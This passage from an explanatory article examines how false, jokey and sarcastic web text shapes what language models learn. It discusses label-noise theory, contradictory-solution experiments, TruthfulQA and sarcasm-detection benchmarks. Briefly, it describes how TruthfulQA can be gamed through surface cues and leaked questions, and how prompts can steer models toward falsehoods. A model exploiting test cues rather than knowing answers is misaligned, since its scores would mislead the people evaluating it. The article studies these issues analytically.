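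Real language models are far more complicated, and the proof assumes unlimited data, so it can't show at what model size junk stops mattering. The proof also assumes that the tasks are separable. Random strings and shuffled pages nearly meet this assumption because a few words are enough to identify them. Sarcasm meets it in a forum called "Bad cooking advice", but not when someone makes a deadpan joke in a serious thread. If the same input can be followed by either a sincere answer or a joke, extra capacity doesn't separate them, and the best the model can do is predict the mixture.

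### Where more capability should not help

Mohri and colleagues expect their result to fail for false text that looks exactly like good text. They write that a model will learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. In their account, wrong continuations of ordinary sentences harm a large model, but unusual kinds of document do not.

They also worked out when a filter would help with such errors. In a simple model where each similar training example counts as one vote for its answer, a filter improves the prediction only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If forty of a hundred pages about the bridge give the right year, a filter that removes half of the wrong pages and none of the right ones raises the share of correct votes from 40% to 57%. A filter that removes nine tenths of both leaves it at 40%. The usual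 pipelines, which don't check facts, may be closer to the second case.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much convincing false text the web contains. Mohri and colleagues think there is little, and checked briefly. They took questions from four subjects of the MMLU exam, found Common Crawl documents with matching keywords, and had the language model GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table shows the average number of documents with each judgment.

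| Subject | Supports | Contradicts | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents were at least twelve times as common as contradicting ones in every subject. This is encouraging for exam questions, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects with rare keywords, and most people who write about medical genetics on the web know something about it. The ratio could be much worse for diets, vaccines or politics, where misinformation is common, or for topics people joke about, such as pizza. Mohri and colleagues mention that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories and accept that a model trained on all of it may learn some falsehoods.

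Mohri and colleagues found another limit in their own experiments. They trained a 330-million-parameter model on twice as much shuffled text as normal text. Averaged over whole documents, it predicted text better than the model trained on normal text alone, but it had no advantage on the first token. At that point there is no earlier text to show whether the document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to allow for the possibility that it is. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to do any better here.

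They consider this unimportant because people rarely use a model for only a few tokens. It may matter more for jokes and errors. Even if a pretrained model can tell a cook's posts from a joker's in a long thread, a short question gives it little context to show which of them should answer.

The experiments also leave out much of modern training. The models all had the same standard design, and none was fine-tuned. The web text dates from before 2023, so it contains little writing by AI. The small samples contained few duplicate pages. Mohri and colleagues doubt that more duplicates would change their conclusions, but they didn't test this.

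### Lower loss and true answers

Nearly all of this evidence is about loss, and even on ordinary tasks a lower loss does not guarantee better results. Ru and colleagues compared noise spread over the whole vocabulary with noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, each making up 5% of the training data. The model trained with concentrated noise had the lower loss on clean text. But when they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to sort reviews and news posts, that model averaged 69.8% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the other. The difference is small and vanished with a slightly more complex classifier, so it may not be very robust.

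For truth, the gap can be much larger. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of test questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, all the models they tested gave mostly wrong answers, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. We would expect this if larger models are better at predicting web text, since a popular misconception is a likely continuation.

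However, when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully about them, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. When it contained conspiracy theories instead, the share fell below 20%. Neither prompt included information about the questions, so the model had learned at least some of the true answers along with the false ones, and the prompt influenced which it gave.

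This fits the idea that models keep different writers apart, but it also shows why that ability isn't enough. In Andreas's view, a model trained on text by people who disagree has no single set of beliefs, only those of whichever writer it is predicting. Marks and colleagues think later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a pretrained model can simulate. A more capable model might simulate both Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist more accurately, but the pretraining loss does not favor answering a user's question as Professor Smith would.

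## The view that the pattern of errors decides

A third view is that what a model learns from bad text depends on how the errors relate to one another, not just on how much bad text there is or how much of it the model can absorb. The right answer still stands out among random errors, but a model learns a mistake that many writers share, and a larger model or one trained for longer learns it just as well.

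The claim about random errors is based on a 1988 proof. The claim about shared errors follows from simple arithmetic, and recent experiments with small models mostly support it, with one unexplained exception.

### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a new customs official who has to learn to recognize smugglers. During training, inspectors search every traveler and tell the official who was smuggling. Sometimes they overlook a stash, or arrest an innocent person because someone else hid contraband in their luggage. The official wants a rule based on visible signs such as nervousness, but no rule will fit all the examples because some are wrong. Angluin and Laird proved that picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is enough, provided that the mistakes are independent and affect less than half of the examples.

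Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short derivation. Let e be the share of wrong labels, and d the share of travelers that a rule misjudges. The rule disagrees with a label if the label is right and the rule is wrong, or if the label is wrong and the rule is right:

disagreement = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

A perfect rule, with d = 0, disagrees with a share e of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more, as long as e is below one half. So random errors don't change which rule is best, but they make the rules harder to tell apart. With 30% wrong labels, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule that misjudges a fifth of travelers disagrees with 38%, a gap of 8 points instead of the 20 there would be with correct labels.

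Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many examples. In general, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Share of wrong labels | Data needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 2,500 |

A better learning method can't avoid this need for more data. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the amount of data needed grows by the same factor even for a learner with a quantum computer.

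The formula partly supports both of the other views. At 10% noise, a developer with plenty of web text can simply use more of it. Near 50%, cleaning helps far more, because reducing wrong labels from 45% to 40% is as useful as collecting four times the data.

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers. When a question has many, such as what year the bridge opened, the right answer can still be the most common one even if most writers are wrong.

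### When the errors agree

Suppose 60% of writers share one misconception, and a learner adopts the answer found on most of the pages it has read. The table shows how often the learner adopts the wrong answer, both in this case and when the misconception is less common.

| Pages read | 40% of writers share the misconception | 60% share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

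Training on more text corrects a misconception that is less common in the text than the truth, but reinforces one that is more common. Angluin and Laird excluded error rates above one half for this reason. Labels that are wrong more than half the time still contain information, but they fit the opposite of the true rule just as well, so the labels alone cannot determine which rule is correct.

Even a low overall error rate can keep a model from learning the right rule if the errors are concentrated on a rare case. Diochnos presents a result by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can replace some of the examples. If two rules differ only on one rare case, which makes up 5% of the original examples, the adversary can use every opportunity to insert that case with the wrong label. Once the adversary controls about 4.8% of the examples, the rare case appears equally often with each label, and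 no amount of data will show which rule is right.

Popular misconceptions can have a similar effect without an adversary, because they cluster on particular subjects. A collection of text might be 99% accurate overall and still be mostly wrong about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Developers can therefore take only limited reassurance from an average, such as the low rate of contradicting documents that Mohri and colleagues found for exam subjects.

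### Training on contradictory solutions

The official in Angluin and Laird's example looks for a single rule. A language model learns to reproduce the mixture it has read, so if half the answers in that mixture are wrong, it could learn the right ones and still give wrong ones half the time. Krestnikov tested whether models favor the right answer at all when right and wrong ones are equally common.

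A program generated 5,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions, in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of training text, the wrong solutions contained unpredictable slips, so 3(2x + 5) − 4x might simplify to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they followed the same false rule every time. If the rule were to multiply only the first term in a bracket, it would give 2x + 5.

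Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each set and then measured how much probability they gave to the correct solution:

share = p(correct) ÷ [p(correct) + sum of p(wrong) over every wrong solution the program could have written]

A model that merely reproduced the training frequencies would score exactly 50%, so a higher score shows a preference for the correct solution.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
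|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the wrong solution had random errors, but only 48.8% when it followed the consistent rule. The second figure is slightly below half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was 49.3%.

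The smaller models' low scores don't show that they favored mistakes. A model that is poor at arithmetic spreads some probability over wrong solutions that were not in its training text, and the formula counts all of them. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on text with no wrong solutions. The model with 3.5 million parameters still scored 64.1%, while the one with 86 million scored 99.7%.

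Larger models produced the same contrast. Krestnikov trained models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The models gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability against random errors, and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule. A sevenfold increase in size made little difference to either result. But even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and all were trained on relatively little text, so the experiment can't rule out a change at much greater scale.

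Models favor the false rule when it is more common than the truth. Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had a weaker effect. In one set of training text, every problem came with one correct solution and four different wrong ones. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by matching these frequencies.

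The models' written answers differed too. Both 86-million-parameter models' training data had one wrong solution for every correct one. When each model wrote out its most likely solution, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and the one trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread probability over different wrong solutions, so the correct solution can be the most likely one even if its total probability hasn't risen. A user who sees only the answer would still benefit.

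A further experiment suggests that the outcome depends on whether a model can predict which mistake will appear. Krestnikov had the program choose each wrong answer from a fixed list of ten options, using a single digit from the problem. The models could learn this, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way no model learned, the share stayed above 50%. The models may just have become less sure of the correct answer, which was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the training text. The fall therefore does not prove that they came to prefer the mistakes.

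### How pairwise tests exaggerated the preference

Researchers usually test for such a preference by checking whether a model gives the correct answer more probability than one wrong answer. This makes models look better than they are. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. It passes every comparison, but it will be wrong half the time if it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution more probability in 87.4% of such comparisons, but the correct solution's share of the total probability was 59.0%.

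An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper relied on these comparisons, and Krestnikov has since withdrawn three of its claims. Two of them were that the preference for the truth appears at every model size and that models slightly favor a consistent false rule over the truth. Shorter solutions turned out to have caused the second result.

The third withdrawn claim was that models resist a false system more strongly the more complicated it is. Some of the evidence came from training text with two false rules for each type of problem and a random choice between them. The correct solution had 48% of the total probability whether there was one false rule or two. Its share of comparisons won rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two because the wrong solutions split the rest of the probability between two forms, which made each form easier to beat.

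The paper is still called *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, after the idea that models favor the truth because one compact set of rules is easier to store than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov now treats this idea as the motivation for the experiments, not as something they measured.

One consistent rule did not fit the pattern. It added a fixed number to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 55.6% of the probability, and one with 3.5 million assigned it 62.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation, so it remains unclear which consistent errors models resist. In another variant, Krestnikov added checks that connected the false rule to other kinds of problem. The correct solution did better there as well, but only on the unreliable pairwise measure. If that result held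 up, it would suggest that models can resist real misconceptions, which often contradict other things people write. The false rules in the main experiments contradicted only the correct solutions.

### The answer as a mixture of sources

Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions looked alike, so a model could not predict which kind would come next. On the web, the context often indicates which to expect, as the winking emoji did in the joke threads about cheese. The probability of a right answer is then an average over the possible kinds of source, weighted by how likely each is given the context.

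Suppose every writer is either sincere and right 95% of the time, or joking and right 5% of the time. If the context makes a sincere writer 90% likely, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. If the context makes a sincere writer only 30% likely, the probability drops to 32%. The model's knowledge of the subject is the same in both cases, and only its guess about who is writing changes.

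Jokers do more harm when they all tell the same joke. If a model gives sincere writers 30% weight, about two thirds of the probability goes to the jokers' wrong answers. Glue is by far the most likely answer if all the jokers recommend it, but if they split evenly among twenty different jokes, each joke gets about 3%, and a model that picks its most likely answer will be right.

Filtering jokes out of the training data raises the weight a model gives to sincere writers before it has seen any context. A more capable model picks up more clues from the context, which can raise or lower that weight. Neither is certain to help with a question that mostly jokers have answered. For example, few people sincerely ask how many rocks they should eat a day, so satire may supply most of the answers even though it makes up very little of the web.

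The calculation also assumes that sincere writers are usually right. If only 40% of them are right about knuckles and arthritis, a model that puts 90% weight on sincere writers gives the right answer a probability of 36.5%. The model would do better if it separated well-informed writers from the rest, but this is harder than recognizing jokes because people who believe a myth sound sincere.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

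The questions in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which Andreas used to show the effect of a "Professor Smith" prompt, target sincere misconceptions of this kind. The 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition, and some people would answer them wrongly. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to find "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They contrasted these with ordinary failures of learning, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that had learned more from the same text should get the multiplication right, but they expected it to do worse on imitative falsehoods.

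In 2021, the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you can't see anything in it, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Even with the most helpful prompt, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

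Two features of the test exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying little of use. They also tested more than half of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it reliably answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But larger models also did worse in model families other than GPT-3, so question selection can't fully explain the trend.

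The trend has since reversed. In 2025 the test's creators wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often get the highest scores. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on the new version, in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer.

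This progress does not show that larger size stopped models from imitating misconceptions. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, whereas current models also receive extensive training to make them helpful and accurate. Lin and colleagues had suggested that such training was more promising than making models larger.

The test is also easier to beat than it looks. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The creators responded with the two-answer version, but Namjoo and colleagues found clues to the true answer there too. They gave a simple classifier only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful clue, because the right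 answer to a question about a myth often denies the myth. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that the questions have leaked into training data. High scores today may therefore reflect a mix of real improvement, familiarity with the questions, and a style of answering that happens to match the clues.

### Truthful writers as a group

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a way for models to learn which sources are well informed. No single source is right about everything. But if truthful sources resemble each other, for example in their formal style or the facts they agree on, a model can learn to treat them as a group, which the researchers call a persona. The model could then expect a source that is accurate about vaccines to be accurate about the climate too.

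They tested this with small models trained on equations by invented authors. Each mathematical symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the training text, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other version, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, so no group was consistently truthful.

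The researchers then looked at an author who had been right about three symbols and whose use of a fourth was not in the training text. When the training text included a truthful group, the model predicted that this author would be right about the fourth symbol too. Without that group, it predicted that the author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the text was wrong about that symbol. Both versions of the text contained the true meaning of every symbol, but the version without a truthful group had no pattern connecting the true statements to each other.

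Joshi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict answers from the model's internal state just before it completed an equation. The classifiers recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author was writing. They were much less accurate for the answer to an unrelated calculation. So the model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fitted the author, as the mixture account predicts. In these experiments, though, every equation began with its author's name, whereas a model trained on web text usually has to infer what kind of author wrote it.

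Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they fine-tuned it on false answers instead, the rate fell to 10%. Fine-tuning on a similar number of ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. Using 20% of the TruthfulQA questions worked about as well as using 80%, which suggests that the model had switched to imitating a different kind of source rather than learned new facts.

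The rise to 74% probably overstates the effect. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned to deny things. Their figure comes from an automatic judge, and human graders recorded a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so at least the switch toward falsehood carried over to new questions.

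If models identify truthful sources by features those sources share, the most dangerous errors would be those that reliable sources have in common. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" spread through scientific papers, whose style is normally a sign of accuracy. A model that relied on that style would have been more likely to learn the phrase from those papers than from a joke forum.

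*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones can also be unstable. The researchers tested copies of the Olmo 3 models saved at many points during pretraining. They showed each copy some obviously true and obviously false claims with the correct labels, then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only to recognize what sounds true would get these wrong.

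The models repeatedly switched between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, even after trillions of tokens of training. In a related test, the models had to solve simple sums after seeing examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. When it scored 0%, it had presumably gone back to continuing the sequence instead of adding.

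These results support the claim that more text alone doesn't reliably make a model favor true answers. They also partly contradict the claim that size makes no difference, because larger models followed misleading patterns less often, although they showed the same swings on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text it was trained on most recently can determine which one it uses. They also report that developers can reduce the swings by choosing that text deliberately.

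## How well models recognise sarcasm and falsehood

The argument for capability depends on models being able to tell when a writer is joking. Researchers measure this ability, called *detection*, by showing a model a text and asking whether it is sarcastic, false or unreliable. A model that is good at detection might still learn the wrong thing from a joke in training, but a model that can't spot the joke can't treat it differently from a sincere answer.

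The best models now recognise nearly all sarcasm that is clear from the text alone. They do worse on real posts and dialogue, but people make many mistakes there too, and some posts don't contain enough information for anyone to tell whether they are sarcastic.

### Who decides what counts as sarcastic

A sarcasm test consists of labelled texts, and a model's score depends on how well its answers match the labels. The labels can come from the people who wrote the texts or from readers.

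Many Reddit users label their sarcasm by ending a comment with "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used these labels to identify 1.3 million sarcastic comments in a corpus of 533 million. They included only users who had already used "/s", since its absence means little if the user has never heard of it.

The researchers checked 500 comments marked "/s" and 500 unmarked ones by hand. The "/s" meant something other than sarcasm in only 1% of the marked comments, but 2% of the unmarked comments were clearly sarcastic. Marked comments make up just 0.25% of the collection, so unmarked sarcasm would outnumber marked sarcasm by about eight to one. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten sarcastic unmarked comments. People also tend to leave out the mark when they think a joke is obvious, so the test counts some of the easiest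 sarcasm as sincere.

Reader labels measure whether a text comes across as sarcastic, not whether its author meant it to be. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, with an explanation of the sarcastic one and a plain rewording. Groups of three readers then labelled tweets from the collection by majority vote. They missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere.

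One of the sarcastic tweets thanked a writer "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The person who posted it explained that the writer had berated them in front of the audience and accused them of lying about a trip to Singapore. Nobody who missed the event could tell this from the tweet, so a model that labels it sincere is wrong but has interpreted it as well as a stranger could.

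Readers don't always agree with each other either. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.39 for Oprea and Magdy's readers. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) cites earlier results of 0.56 to 0.62 for English and reports almost perfect agreement among native speakers who labeled sarcasm in Yoruba, a West African language. It attributes that agreement to the readers' shared culture and the systematic procedure they followed. Even readers who agree could all be wrong about what the author meant.

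Some researchers have stopped looking for a single right answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which models have to predict how readers' judgments will vary. One of the competition's datasets comes from *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), which collected the writers' own labels and other people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. Predicting a spread of opinions is closer to pretraining than giving a single verdict is.

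### What written text leaves out

Body language and tone of voice help people recognize sarcasm in face-to-face conversation, as Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don’t you get it?!* (2026) points out. Sarcasm datasets often lose these cues and other context as well. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, uses some of Khodak and colleagues' Reddit comments. It notes that many of them make sense only with the image or article under discussion, so it mainly includes longer exchanges.

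Sometimes the missing information is common knowledge. One Reddit user replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to the headline "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton". The joke depends on knowing that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) reports that a model trained to detect sarcasm classified the reply as sincere. A model with more knowledge, or one that used its knowledge better, could have recognised the sarcasm.

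In other cases it helps to know the speaker. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that people's earlier tweets helped predict whether they meant a new one sarcastically, but not whether outsiders would see it as sarcastic. A developer who splits a discussion into separate comments and drops the usernames therefore removes some of the evidence a model would need.

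### The Toronto results

Toronto Metropolitan University reported in May 2026 that an untuned version of the model behind ChatGPT identified about 70% of the sarcastic comments in a Reddit dataset. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama reached 83%, the same as the average person. The figures come from Gole and Miranskyy's paper, which tested models from 2020 to 2023.

They used 3,406 replies from Reddit's politics forum, half of them originally marked "/s", and showed each model the preceding thread. The 70% belongs to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and is its accuracy, the share of all replies it classified correctly. It is not the share of sarcasm it found. To work that out we also need the model's F1 score, which combines the share of sarcastic replies it caught with the share of its "sarcastic" answers that were right. If *t* is the share of sarcastic replies that the model caught and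 *f* is the share of sincere ones that it wrongly flagged, then on a balanced test:

accuracy = (t + 1 − f) ÷ 2 = 0.701

F1 = 2t ÷ (1 + t + f) = 0.748

GPT-4 recognised an estimated 89% of the sarcastic replies, far more than the university's account suggests, but it also called an estimated 49% of the sincere replies sarcastic.

The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, was 83.5% accurate after fine-tuning on other replies from the same forum. By the same calculation, it caught about 83% of the sarcastic replies and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sincere ones.

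The comparison with people is inexact because the models had a harder task. Khodak and colleagues gave five people 100 pairs of replies, each pair from the same thread, and asked which reply was sarcastic. The models had to judge single replies. If a reader's impressions of sarcastic and sincere replies follow two bell curves of equal width, someone who picks correctly from 83% of pairs would judge only 75% of single replies correctly. So the tuned model may have been better than the average person, although 100 pairs are too few to be sure.

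However, the model had also seen thousands of labeled examples from this forum, and may have learned some of the forum's verbal habits. A simple classifier that Khodak and colleagues trained only on counts of words and word pairs picked the sarcastic reply in 76.5% of the political pairs. Words such as "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" were among its strongest clues. According to the university, fine-tuning also made the models worse at other requests.

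A model could score higher than the average person. On pairs from all of Reddit, the five people were right 81.6% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 92% of the time. Many individual mistakes must therefore have come from gaps in one person's knowledge that the others could fill, and a model that knows a little about every hobby might fill them too. On pairs about politics, which all five knew well, voting raised the score only from 83% to 85%. Several people made the same mistake in most of the remaining cases, perhaps because the label was wrong or the thread lacked the necessary clue.

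Larger models did better in Gole and Miranskyy's experiments. The accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3 rose from 73.8% with 0.4 billion parameters to 81.0% with 175 billion. But the newer Llama 2 scored 82.9% with only 7 billion, so size was not the only factor.

### Newer models, newer tests

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on 1,000 short posts about academic research. One sarcastic post praises a finding that "persists across all specifications, provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Half of the posts were sarcastic ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, recognized the sarcasm in all of these. It also made almost no mistakes on the other half, which mixed sarcasm with sincere praise, criticism, questions and descriptions of method. Haman concludes that earlier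 findings based on GPT-3.5 may no longer hold. Very small models still perform poorly. Llama 3.2 3B recognized the sarcasm in only 4% of the posts that GPT-3.5 had misread.

These near-perfect scores apply to unusually clear sarcasm. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if both of them and Claude Opus 4.1 gave it the same label, which removed any sarcasm that one of the three missed. The test therefore shows that cheap models match expensive ones on clear cases, but it can't show how often either kind misses sarcasm written by people.

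Scores on human writing are much lower, though the models in these tests are also older. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on four collections of forum posts, tweets and television dialogue. Its accuracy averaged 68.7%, but fell to 59.4% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. They then built a system in which GPT-4o looked up similar labeled examples, chose a plan and analyzed the text from several angles, which raised the average to 77.7%.

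Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Sarc7* by asking models to name the type of sarcasm. They used 690 lines from television shows, about half of them sarcastic, and sorted the sarcastic ones into seven types. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 57.1%. A model that always answered "not sarcastic" would have scored about 50%. The table shows how often Claude gave the right label under two kinds of prompt, and how often people did.

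| Type of line | Claude, step by step | Claude, comparing emotions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Brooding (annoyance behind politeness) | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |

When prompted to compare the emotion of a line with that of the scene, Claude recognized more sarcasm but misread many more sincere lines. All five models in the study similarly mislabeled a playful tease, "Like you, you big liar!", as obnoxious sarcasm. They had only the script and couldn't hear the actors.

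Sarcasm makes it harder to answer questions about a text, as well as to choose a label for it. Ligeti-Nagy (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about several hundred stories, each in a neutral and a sarcastic version, and the model did notably worse on the sarcastic ones.

Few separate sarcasm scores are available for the leading models of 2026. The industry analyst AIMultiple compared some of them on a combined test of irony, emotion, and offensive and hateful language. GPT-5.5 came first with 80% overall and scored at least 73% on every task, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74% overall. ChatGPT 5.4 mini, a much smaller model, tied for first on irony. That could mean extra capability no longer helps much on this kind of test, perhaps because the remaining errors come from ambiguous texts and doubtful labels.

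The scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 no longer show what good models can do, and those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably don't either. The human results are less dated, because a stranger reading the Edinburgh tweet today knows no more than one did in 2019.

### When sarcasm is rare

Most of these tests contain roughly as many sarcastic texts as sincere ones. Sarcasm is much rarer in ordinary text, which makes a detector's flags far less reliable there. If a detector is right 83% of the time on both kinds of post, and 1% of a million posts are sarcastic, it will catch 8,300 of the 10,000 sarcastic posts. But it will also flag 17% of the 990,000 sincere posts, or 168,300, so fewer than 5% of its flags will be right.

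The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of posts that are sarcastic | Caught | Missed | Sincere posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,300 | 1,700 | 168,300 | 4.7% |
| 12% | 99,600 | 20,400 | 149,600 | 40% |
| 50% | 415,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 83% |

The middle row is realistic for some online discussions. Khodak and colleagues cite a collection of internet arguments in which 12% of the examples were sarcastic, and they found more sarcasm in controversial Reddit forums than in well-moderated ones such as the science forum.

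A developer using this detector to remove sarcasm from ordinary posts would delete about twenty sincere posts for every sarcastic one. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one sincere post in 120. A model in pretraining has an easier task because it can treat a post as 5% likely to be a joke without having to decide whether to flag it.

### What is true and what sounds true

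A model that misses the tone of a post can also fail to recognise that the post is unreliable. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* describes a social media post that repeated unverified allegations about a political figure. Several human readers noticed the sarcastic tone and judged that the post involved misinformation, but the model read it as ordinary political criticism. This is a single case, which the researchers picked because the models had done badly on it.

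A sincere false statement has no sarcastic tone to give it away. To catch it, a model has to compare the statement with what it has learned, but it can easily judge by how plausible the statement sounds instead. The two methods usually give the same answer, so an ordinary true-or-false quiz doesn't show which one a model used. Wen and colleagues therefore used surprising truths and common misconceptions in their September 2026 study, which found that pretrained models switched between the two methods.

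The test included 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "True" and "False", and repeated the test with four random selections of the labeled examples that opened each prompt. The switching seen in Olmo 3 also appeared in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models of Apertus, another open model family.

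The researchers also checked whether the swings in their tests were just noise. The same models' scores on ordinary tests of sentiment, mathematics and general knowledge stayed stable throughout. Training a model for one more step barely changed its answers, so the swings must build up over longer stretches of training. More training did not always improve results. A copy of the larger Olmo 3 model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens did consistently better across the researchers' tests than one trained on 4.9 trillion.

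The design has a weakness, because the right answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception. A model that became more inclined to answer "True" would score higher on the surprising truths and lower on the misconceptions, even if its ability to tell true statements from false ones had not changed. A change in score on one set alone is therefore weak evidence that this ability has changed.

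These were also pretrained models with no further training as assistants. Current assistants do well on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, although its surface clues may help them. Wen and colleagues' result matters more to developers who want to use a pretrained model to judge what is true. A model that has learned that frogs are amphibians may still call them reptiles, depending on when in training the developer saved it.

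### What a better model could catch

A more capable model can help if the evidence is in the text. The mismatch between exaggerated praise and a feeble result shows that the praise is sarcastic, and good models already catch it. The obtuse reply to the question about when the bridge opened is also recognisable, as long as the text still includes the question.

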